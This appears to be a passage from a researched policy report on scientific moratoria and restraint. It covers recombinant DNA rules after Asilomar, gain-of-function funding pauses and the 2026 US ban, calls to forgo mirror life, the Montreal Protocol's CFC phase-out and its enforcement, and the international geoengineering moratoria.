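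Specialists soon doubted that the danger was as great as the Berg letter had suggested. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts on gut infections concluded that adding genes to K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ. K-12 had lost much of its ability to live in the gut, and causing an epidemic requires many traits working together. Virologists who met at Ascot, England, in January 1978 thought that viral DNA inside K-12 would usually be less dangerous than the virus itself. Biologists had also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria seldom make working proteins from those genes.

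At the end of 1978, the NIH lowered the required containment for many experiments and exempted others altogether. These changes relied mainly on expert judgement, but direct evidence followed in 1979. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, had put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into E. coli K-12 under the strictest containment. They reported that the live bacteria had not infected any mice with polyoma. Some forms of the purified DNA could cause infection when injected, though much less readily than the virus. Critics emphasised this exception and pointed out that one virus could not represent them all.

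In 1980 the NIH allowed most work with *E. coli* K-12 at the lowest level of containment. Two years later it replaced the remaining prohibitions with case-by-case review, but rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. The guidelines remain in force. In August 2026 the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research.

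### The Cambridge review board

Harvard's plans for a P3 laboratory led to a separate moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of the university's scientists opposed the plans, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council then asked Harvard and MIT to suspend P3 research for three months, and later extended the suspension.

The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a small group of residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, including a nurse, an engineer and a businessman who sold heating oil. The board heard from scientists on both sides and staged a mock trial in which the scientists could question each other. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, such as a city biohazards committee and more testing of the bacteria.

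The council made these rules law in February. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the law covered private companies as well as universities. Several biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, so the law did not drive the industry away, although the city's universities were a strong reason to locate there.

The Cambridge board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, which suggests that the decision to resume did not depend entirely on who made it. But federal rules already existed when the residents on the board met, so they were choosing whether to add to those rules.

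### Did the scientists judge their own case?

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. They had also kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright later argued that this reduced a social question to a technical one about laboratory safety, which molecular biologists could claim to answer themselves. In her account, competition with other countries and the prospect of profit also helped weaken the controls, and the expert meetings of 1977 and 1978 gave too little weight to doubters.

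The biochemist Erwin Chargaff raised a more basic objection in a 1976 letter to Science. He wrote that nobody can take back a new form of life, and asked what right scientists had to take such a risk.

Berg replied in Nature in 2008 that the meeting succeeded partly because it left the wider ethical questions aside. Scientists could agree on how to contain a bacterium, but would probably never have agreed on whether to alter human genes. Those who wanted the research had also made real sacrifices, and the rules they wrote were stricter than most of them later thought necessary. By the end of 1978, the NIH had added more members of the public to its advisory committee.

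These replies are stronger against the charge that the scientists were careless than against the charge that they had no right to decide alone. Decades of widespread use of recombinant DNA have not produced the epidemics people feared. But this does not show that the process would have caught a real danger, since almost everyone at Asilomar wanted to resume the research. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later controversies, because many more scientists now have commercial interests and public positions to defend. His doubt is relevant to people who cite Asilomar as a model for other fields, as some AI researchers have done when calling for a pause.

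### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, and the dispute is about work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In late 2011 the public learned that two laboratories had modified H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people, so that it could spread between mammals. Supporters of the work said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, while opponents feared an accident or misuse.

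In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments they wanted to do, to allow time for discussion. The pause lasted a year. The researchers themselves ended it in January 2013, saying it had served its purpose, but asked colleagues to keep waiting in countries that had not yet decided on their rules. One of these was the United States, which introduced a special funding review the next month.

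Accidents in US government laboratories led to the next pause. In the summer of 2014, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The NIH halted about 20 projects but later exempted around half, some of which it considered important for surveillance or developing treatments.

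| Measure | What it covered | Condition for ending it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, January 2012 | Work that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | Time for public discussion and new national rules | The researchers ended it in January 2013 |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | New federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | A federal policy on funding such work | The NIH ended it in December 2017, after White House and health department decisions |
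| Oversight policy, May 2024 | Federally funded work on a wider range of pathogens | None, because it required review rather than a pause | The White House adopted it and later replaced it |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research | At first a new policy, later also agency guidance and a review body | The president imposed it, and federal agencies must meet the conditions |
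| Funding ban, July 2026 | Seven categories of research on any biological agent | None, but a review at least every four years | The White House |

The 2014 pause ended once the government had a procedure for reviewing proposals. A consulting firm had produced a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, but its estimates of how often accidents would happen were very uncertain. Rowe and Martin could test whether a weakened bacterium would infect a mouse, but no comparable experiment could show whether a laboratory would accidentally release a virus in the next 20 years. Supporters and opponents could therefore agree that the assessment's figures were uncertain and still disagree about what to do.

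The 2017 policy required the health department to review projects expected to create especially dangerous pathogens, but only a handful ever reached that review. After the Covid-19 pandemic, government advisers said its definitions were too narrow. The 2024 policy therefore covered more pathogens and required researchers and their institutions to identify risky projects themselves. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Donald Trump signed his executive order the day before. He cited the danger of laboratory accidents and the possibility that one had caused the pandemic, although many scientists think the evidence points to an animal origin.

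The order suspended funding at least until a replacement policy was ready, and required that policy within 120 days. The policy took more than 14 months. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, then kept the suspension in place until agencies had issued guidance and set up an independent review body, so publishing the policy was no longer enough to end the suspension.

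### The funding ban of July 2026

The new policy prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if the results could seriously harm society. Research with a smaller risk of such an outcome can receive funding only after the independent body has reviewed it. Researchers must assess their own projects and stop immediately if the work moves into the prohibited category. If they fail to report this, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

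The policy applies mainly to federally funded research. Banning privately funded research would require a new law, as the American law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in its summary of 17 November. The 120-day period for issuing guidance ended that day, and the summary mentioned no guidance. Another part of the policy gives agencies 180 days, which would run until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline and keeps all flagged projects paused in the meantime.

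Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so the tuberculosis projects are very different from the bird flu experiments that began the dispute. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease.

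Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such experiments, welcomed the same flexibility. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he argues that no list can cover everything biologists might do, so uncertain cases need individual review. He is probably right about lists, but individual review helps only if the reviewers exist and reach decisions. Until they do, a tuberculosis project can be delayed along with a far more dangerous one.

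### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and experts estimate that doing so would take another 10 to 30 years.

Scientists were once enthusiastic about creating mirror bacteria. At a workshop in February 2019, biologists and ethicists chose them as a promising project for the US National Science Foundation, according to the article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That year, the foundation gave nearly $4 million to two university groups that hoped to build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

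In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in Science that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and resist the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria. An escaped strain could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The researchers recommended that nobody create such organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror life. They were able to ask for restraint before any laboratory had much to lose, which avoids the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is hard to control because people already depend on it.

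*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that participants at a February 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed an appeal with a similar condition. At a conference in Paris that June, Margaret Buckingham, the ethics chair of the Institut Pasteur, said that research to create mirror life should not go ahead. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders have said they will not support such work, but Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

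There is less agreement about what else to restrict. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines because the body does not easily break them down, and few people want to ban them. The dispute is mostly about a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. It could make useful molecules cheaply, but it would also be a step towards making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody make one. He could accept it if scientists promised never to put it into a cell, though such a promise would be hard to enforce once the ribosome existed.

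Participants at a US workshop in September 2025 were also divided. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one speaker's view that a mirror ribosome might be a red line and another's that it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risks. Others said important evidence was missing, or that natural barriers might prevent a self-replicating mirror organism. The Academies did not endorse any of these individual opinions. The organisers of another workshop proposed treating mirror life as a "learning technology", according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*.

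Calls for binding rules on mirror organisms grew stronger in 2026. According to ECOticias, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers urged governments in March to create a global forum to agree on limits. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend starting work on laws and treaties at once because they take so long. The American funding ban of July covers the creation of mirror organisms, but only in a footnote, and it does not stop private or foreign laboratories. No government is known to have passed a law against making mirror organisms.

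It is also unclear what evidence could justify lifting the restraint. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Fady thinks scientists could test the immune response in an ordinary laboratory without bringing mirror life any closer. However, testing a whole mirror bacterium would require making one, and its effects on soils and oceans would be even harder to study safely.

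## CFCs: withdrawing chemicals already in worldwide use

Unlike mirror life, which nobody had made when biologists asked for restraint, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been in use for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer. This part of the stratosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. American chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as refrigerants to replace poisonous gases such as sulfur dioxide. Because CFCs don't burn or poison people, manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam, air conditioners and solvents for cleaning electronics.

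### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are so unreactive that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

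Ozone loss is greatest over Antarctica in spring. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, explains that a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form that amplify the loss. Reactions on these clouds turn stable chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone once sunlight returns.

CFC-11, used mainly in foam, has an average lifetime of about 52 years in the atmosphere, and CFC-12, a common refrigerant, about 102 years. If all emissions stopped today, 38% of the CFC-11 now in the air and 61% of the CFC-12 would still be there in 50 years.

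### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974) that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. They had calculations and laboratory data, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone, but it didn't specify what evidence would be enough.

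American consumers reacted before their government did, cutting their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community capped its CFC production capacity and reduced aerosol use by 30%. World CFC production fell for some years, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

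In March 1985, governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. In the negotiations, each side had proposed the measure that would cost it least. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, a use they had already given up. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories were not yet using in full.

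Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in winds or solar activity.

### What governments did not know in 1987

Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica that month. On 30 September the scientists announced that ozone was low where reactive chlorine was high, which was strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole. A review the following March found that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere.

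Forecasts of the eventual worldwide ozone loss had also kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences predicted about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. Someone looking only at the latest figures could reasonably have argued that the problem was shrinking. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty imposed real costs to prevent dangers inferred from theory rather than firm data.

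The argument from option value favoured cutting CFCs even though it was still uncertain whether they depleted the ozone layer. Countries could resume production if the theory proved wrong, but they could not remove CFCs that had already reached the stratosphere.

The Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries would freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then reduce it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The 50% cut was a compromise between the United States, which wanted to eliminate almost all use eventually, and the European Community, which preferred a much smaller cut.

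The 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A country that regretted the agreement therefore needed a very large majority on its side to stop the cut.

### Entry into force and trade with outsiders

The Protocol could take effect once it had been ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. This rule made the treaty depend on the biggest users, whereas the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later gave dozens of named countries a veto. The Protocol entered into force on schedule on 1 January 1989.

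The Montreal Protocol required its parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. Parties later had to ban exports to non-parties, as well as imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it was making the same cuts. The rules kept factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and selling their output back to its members.

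The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade rules changed each government's incentives. Suppose a country saves 10 a year by staying out of the treaty, but would lose 20 if all its trading partners stopped trading the goods covered by the rules with it. If partners with 30% of that trade have joined, it loses only 6, which is less than it saves, so it stays out. At 70%, it would lose 14, so it joins. Once participation passes 50%, joining is the better choice, and each new member gives the remaining countries more reason to join. The threat works best if it persuades every country to join, because then no trade has to be stopped. Every UN member state is now a party.

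The threat of trade restrictions would be less effective against a "free driver" in solar geoengineering, a country that cools the planet on its own. A country that stayed outside the Protocol lost access to a market for the goods it wanted to make. Because a country that cools the planet has nothing to sell, other states would have to restrict unrelated trade, at greater cost to themselves.

### Later deadlines, money and exemptions

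Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. But China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, because they expected demand for refrigerators to grow and did not want to pay for more expensive chemicals to solve a problem that richer countries had largely caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra costs of switching. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

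Governments still negotiate the size of this fund every three years. They provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027–2029, the treaty's technical panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If the panel is right, the fund will cover 41% to 57% of the need, and some developing countries may find it hard to meet their deadlines.

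The treaty also let parties exempt essential uses with no good alternative, such as asthma inhalers, which contained CFCs for many years after the general phase-out. A larger exemption covers feedstocks, chemicals that factories convert into other products. Negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) argues that emissions from feedstock use are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

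### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by the Protocol through a procedure called adjustment. Any proposal must circulate for six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

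The original rule also required the supporters to account for at least half of total consumption. Industrial countries used most of the chemicals, so together they could block any proposal. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced this test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so that neither group could impose cuts on the other. For example, if 70 developing and 30 industrial countries voted, a proposal backed by 60 developing and 10 industrial countries would have 70% of the votes but would fail, because only a third of the industrial countries supported it.

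The parties have so far adopted all adjustments by consensus, so nobody has seen how an outvoted government would behave. The possibility of a vote may make consensus easier, because a single objector knows it cannot block the proposal. A party can withdraw on a year's notice once it has been subject to controls for four years, but it would then face the trade restrictions.

To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In June 1990 they tightened CFC limits by adjustment and added other chemicals, such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride, by amendment. The adjustment came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment did not come into force until August 1992.

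Some adjustments only replace a number. In 1995 the parties cut the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), temporary substitutes that do less damage to ozone, without needing any parliament to ratify the change. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight", a percentage used to calculate each industrial country's allowance.

For CFCs, two rounds of adjustment turned a partial reduction into a complete phase-out:

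| Decision | Cuts for industrial countries | Cuts for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% from mid-1998 | 50% from mid-2008 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | 100% from 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | 100% from 2010, confirmed in 1995 |

The 1987 limits would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising for decades. Demanding a full phase-out then might have produced no treaty, since several governments doubted the science and manufacturers doubted that they could replace CFCs in time. The parties could start with a modest cut because they could easily increase it as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

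The difference between the two procedures still matters. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many products and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce their use. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) says this should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Because HFCs were new to the treaty, the agreement required an amendment. Iran has still not ratified it, and an Iranian official blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026). Iran is therefore bound by the limits on CFCs but not those on HFCs.

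### Did substitutes make agreement easy?

Industry already had substitutes for CFCs in most spray cans, which could use propane or butane, often at lower cost. Substitutes were much less available for refrigeration, foam and electronics, so the common explanation that they made the treaty succeed is only partly right. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were cheap and legal. In 1986 it said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Its main replacement for CFC-12 in car air conditioners went on sale only after the treaty had taken effect.

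Edward Parson's study of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), found that much of the progress on substitutes came after governments had agreed to cuts. The Protocol's technical panels brought together engineers from the companies that used CFCs, who often discovered that their companies could stop using the chemicals sooner than expected. Electronics firms, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards with other solvents or change the soldering process so the boards needed no cleaning.

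Cass Sunstein puts more weight on American interests in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), which compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. He and Barrett both cite a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency of the costs and benefits to the United States, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| All countries follow the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
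| Only the United States makes the cuts | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefits came from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Benefits that distant are hard to estimate, and their value depends on how much weight to give people not yet born. But even if the agency had overestimated them twentyfold, cutting CFCs without other countries would still have been worth more than three times its cost to the United States. The cuts were therefore worthwhile without a treaty, although the country gained far more if others joined.

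Industry also changed its position for commercial reasons. In 1986 an alliance of American producers and users of CFCs came out in favour of international limits. Its members expected US regulation anyway and did not want foreign competitors to escape it. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont also saw an opportunity. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and were not very profitable, and few rivals could match its research on replacements. But in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut. Less than three weeks later, after the scientific review had linked CFCs to ozone loss over populated areas, the company announced that it would stop making them. If profit had been its only motive, it would have had little reason to wait for the review.

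Substitutes clearly helped, since few governments would have agreed to give up refrigeration, but they were partly a result of regulation. The American figures also don't explain why developing countries joined. For many of them, the fund and the trade rules probably mattered more. Countries that had already decided to cut their use would have reduced emissions somewhat without a treaty, so the treaty's separate effect is hard to measure.

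### Unexpected CFC-11 emissions after 2012

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. CFC-11 still leaked from old foam and refrigerators, but the leaks should have shrunk each year. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. The gap between concentrations in the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

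The Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and *The New York Times* then visited or contacted Chinese foam makers. Several admitted using CFC-11, which they preferred because it was cheap and worked well.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and the researchers used computer models of the winds to trace the air back to its origin. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from elsewhere, because large areas of the world had no station close enough to detect their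 emissions.

China inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and tightened its control of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had also dropped sharply. The parties asked for more research and information but did not formally find China in breach of the treaty. The scientists who tracked the decline expected little lasting harm to the ozone layer, provided illegal production did not resume.

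The episode is encouraging because scientists detected the violation without the violators' cooperation, and it ended within a few years. But detection took about six years, and countries' own reports had not revealed the violation. The monitoring network still has large gaps. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed an unexplained difference between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, but only encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily.

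### The recovery of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol, but the atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that these substances peaked in the Antarctic stratosphere around 2000 and have since fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. Foam and equipment made decades ago still leak these substances.

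WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continued. The Antarctic ozone layer would then recover 79 years after the Protocol was signed, although industrial countries gave up almost all CFC use within nine years of signing. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

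Researchers cited in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover by the 2070s, later than earlier estimates. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. The parties could reduce feedstock emissions by tightening their rules, but the Protocol does not cover debris from rockets and satellites.

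The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Chlorine levels barely changed between the two years, but the polar vortex was unusually strong in 2026. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. In 2009, he and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that it would lose two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

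## Geoengineering: the international moratoria and those who act outside them

Governments agreed to withdraw CFCs after industry had spread them around the world, but they have tried to limit geoengineering before anyone uses it at full scale. Geoengineering includes both removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight. The first international dispute was over ocean fertilisation, a method of carbon removal.

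In some parts of the ocean, especially around Antarctica, microscopic plants called phytoplankton have most of the nutrients they need but too little iron. Adding iron makes them multiply, and they absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. If dead plankton sink to the deep sea, their carbon can stay there for centuries. If animals eat them near the surface, most of it soon returns to the air.

In 2007 Planktos, a small Californian company, announced that it would spread up to 100 tonnes of iron dust over about 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, west of the Galápagos Islands. It hoped to sell carbon credits to customers who wanted to offset their emissions. Scientific advisers to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties on dumping at sea, warned that nobody knew enough about the effects to justify large releases. Planktos gave up in February 2008 because it could not raise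 the money, which it blamed on its critics.

### The decisions of 2008

In May 2008, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the main treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, met in Bonn. They asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and an effective global system to regulate it. They made an exception for small scientific studies in coastal waters, provided nobody used the studies to sell carbon offsets. Oceanographers objected that the iron-poor waters they needed to study were mostly far from any coast.

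In October the parties to the London treaties adopted their own resolution that governments should not allow ocean fertilisation except for legitimate scientific research. They did not confine that research to coastal waters. Neither decision was legally binding.

The difference between the two exceptions led to a dispute within months. Early in 2009 a German and Indian team set out to add several tonnes of iron to about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. Germany's environment ministry wanted to stop the experiment because of the CBD decision, but the research ministry let it proceed after further reviews. The plankton bloomed, but small crustaceans ate much of it and little carbon sank. This result was useful evidence against the commercial plans, yet a strict reading of the CBD text would have prevented the experiment.

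### The iron release off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 a company owned by the village of Old Massett, on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, released about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific roughly 370 km offshore. Russ George, who had run Planktos, advised the project. The villagers had borrowed around C$2.5 million for it, hoping that more plankton would feed more salmon and that they could sell carbon credits.

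The release became widely known in October, when *The Guardian* reported it. Satellite images showed a bloom covering up to 10,000 square kilometres. Supporters pointed to large salmon catches the next year, but salmon numbers vary greatly, and one release without a comparison area could not show that the iron was responsible. Canadian officials searched the company's offices in 2013, but no prosecution is known to have followed.

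The law was unclear partly because of how the London Protocol defines dumping. The Protocol restricts the disposal of waste at sea, but placing material there for another purpose does not count as dumping unless it is contrary to the treaty's aims. A company could therefore argue that it was adding material to feed fish, and that this was not dumping.

### The amendment of 2013

In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol agreed to an amendment that covers material placed in the sea for geoengineering. Governments would have to prohibit any activity on an attached list, unless the list allowed permits for it. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, which governments could permit only as legitimate scientific research. The parties can add other methods.

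The amendment enters into force 60 days after two thirds of the Protocol's parties have accepted it, and binds only the parties that have accepted it. The Protocol has more than 50 parties, so the amendment needs about 36 acceptances. By 2024 it had six. So few governments may have accepted it because no commercial project at the time made acceptance urgent, and the 2008 resolution already discouraged such projects. But the amendment will be of little use if governments begin ratifying only when a project is about to start, because dozens of them must ratify it before it takes effect.

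In a 2023 statement that is also non-binding, the parties to the two London treaties said governments should put off four other types of marine geoengineering, except for legitimate research. One was marine cloud brightening, which sprays sea salt into low clouds so they reflect more sunlight.

### Reading paragraph 8(w)

In October 2010, at Nagoya, Japan, the CBD's parties extended their 2008 decision to geoengineering in general. The extension is paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, a single long sentence in a list of advice on biodiversity and climate change.

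The geoengineering paragraph of the 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity begins with a reference to the 2008 decision on ocean fertilization. It applies in the absence of "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms", and cites the precautionary approach and Article 14 of the Convention. Article 14 is binding and requires parties, as far as possible, to assess projects that could seriously harm biodiversity.

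Under the main clause, no "climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity" should take place. A footnote provisionally defines these activities as large-scale methods that reduce sunlight or remove carbon from the atmosphere. A government does not need proof of harm before it objects, because the clause covers activities that "may" affect biodiversity. But the footnote refers to large-scale methods, so a very small release might not be covered.

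The restriction lasts "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities", as quoted at the time in C&EN's *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering*. The environmental, social, economic and cultural risks must also have been appropriately considered. It is less clear whether a global regulatory system must exist too. The 2008 decision listed one as a separate condition, while the 2010 text mentions its absence only as the reason for caution. Since the later text says it is consistent with the earlier one, the safer reading is that all the conditions must be met.

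The exception covers small scientific studies in a "controlled setting". They must be necessary to gather specific data, be thoroughly assessed beforehand, and comply with Article 3, which makes states responsible for preventing damage beyond their borders. The text does not define "controlled setting". A laboratory qualifies, but it is unclear whether a balloon that releases a kilogram of powder into the stratosphere does, because researchers may be able to track the powder but cannot contain it.

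The paragraph also does not specify who decides whether the conditions have been met. The Convention has 196 parties (Nyingi and Kantai, 2026, *Summary of the 28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body*), and its conferences decide substantive matters by consensus because the parties never agreed on a voting rule. If only a conference could lift the restriction, any party could keep it in place by objecting. If each government may judge for itself, the most optimistic one can announce that the science is adequate, which is the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse.

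### Is it a moratorium?

C&EN called it a ban, although the decision includes conditions under which it would end. ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, calls the 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation a "de facto moratorium" in its briefing *Protect coastal and marine biodiversity from geoengineering* (2024), and campaigners often describe the 2010 text the same way.

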